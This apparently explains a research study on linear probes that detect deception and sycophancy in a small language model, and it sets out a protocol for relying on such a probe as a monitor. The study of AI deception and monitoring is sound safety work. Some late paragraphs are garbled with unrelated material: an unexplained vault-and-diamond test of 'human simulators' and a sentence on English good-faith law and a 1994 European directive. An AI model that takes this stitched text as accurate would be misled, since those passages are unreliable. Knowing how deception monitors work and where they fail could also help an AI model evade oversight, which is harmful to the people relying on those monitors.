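If a probe fails on new cases because it has learned accidental features of its training data, it might help to limit what it can learn. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tried this by describing each activation with only a few numbers, chosen to reflect the kind of character a model is playing.

For deception, Mahadik and Skapars asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, to play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. Each character answered ten questions about leaving out important information. They averaged the activations at layer 14 for each character, subtracted the average over all characters, and applied *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions along which the characters differ most. The first direction cleanly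 separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones, and the model's default assistant was close to the honest group.

They next took data sets that had played no part in this procedure, five for deception and five for sycophancy. For sycophancy, they built separate directions from characters such as a flatterer and a blunt adviser. They projected each activation *z* onto the first three directions,

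(*z*·*u*₁, *z*·*u*₂, *z*·*u*₃)

and trained a probe on these three numbers. For comparison, they trained another on the full activation. They trained each probe on one data set and tested it on all the others for the same behaviour.

Probes in persona coordinates transferred better than ordinary probes between most pairs of different data sets, and the gains were largest where ordinary probes had transferred poorly. Some did worse when the training and test examples came from the same data set. That loss is acceptable in a monitor that will be used on unfamiliar cases, but a test on familiar cases alone would have made the ordinary probe look better.

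The sycophancy data sets fell into two groups. Ordinary probes transferred well within each group but badly across them. The persona coordinates improved transfer between the groups. A set of directions built from both kinds of harmful character also helped many probes transfer between deception and sycophancy.

Using three numbers instead of thousands could help by itself, because the probe has fewer accidental patterns to learn. Mahadik and Skapars therefore used random directions and the main directions of variation in the data sets' own activations as controls. These controls matter more than the comparison with ordinary probes for judging whether the personas themselves help.

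Several test sets were very small, including all five for sycophancy, which had 40 examples or fewer. With 20 positive and 20 negative examples, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.08, so a modest gain for a single pair of data sets could be chance. The overall pattern is more reliable. Mahadik and Skapars found broadly similar results with an eight-billion-parameter model, but they treat these as secondary evidence.

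### A protocol for relying on a match

Anyone who plans to rely on a match should first write down four things. The table lists them for a hypothetical deception probe, with invented thresholds.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Range tested | One model version, layer 14, conversations in English, lies that the instructions asked for |
| Different kind of case held out | Tasks in which the model misleads someone without an instruction to do so |
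| Retest | After every round of training, before anyone uses the probe on the new version |
| Grounds for withdrawal | AUROC below 0.9 on the held-out kind, or more than 2 missed lies in 100 |

The entry should state how many cases were tested and of what kinds. If a probe misses none of 300 lies drawn at random from one kind, its true miss rate for that kind is probably below 1%, by the usual rule of dividing 3 by the number of trials. This result sets no limit on the probe's miss rate for other kinds of lie.

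Researchers should hold out a whole kind of case until they have fixed the probe and its threshold, because a random tenth of the data would contain the same kinds of case as the rest. For the vault, they could replace the diamond with a fake and have people who don't know about the swap judge the recording. A reporter that simulates those people would say that the diamond is there, but one that simulates the better-informed researchers would still pass, so this test can expose some human simulators but not all.

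A retest on a new version of the model should use the old cases and some new ones. If the old probe fails, researchers can train a fresh probe on the new version to find out whether the information has disappeared or only moved. Comparisons involving English good faith also needed to be checked again after 1994, because those made before the European directive on unfair terms no longer described consumer law.

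Before researchers see the test results, they should decide what would make them withdraw a match. Otherwise, they may explain away each failure as an exception. Once a match meets one of these grounds for withdrawal, people should stop using the probe for decisions in the affected kind of case and review earlier decisions that relied on it. They may keep the match for the kinds of case where it still passes, if they can tell which kind a new case belongs to.
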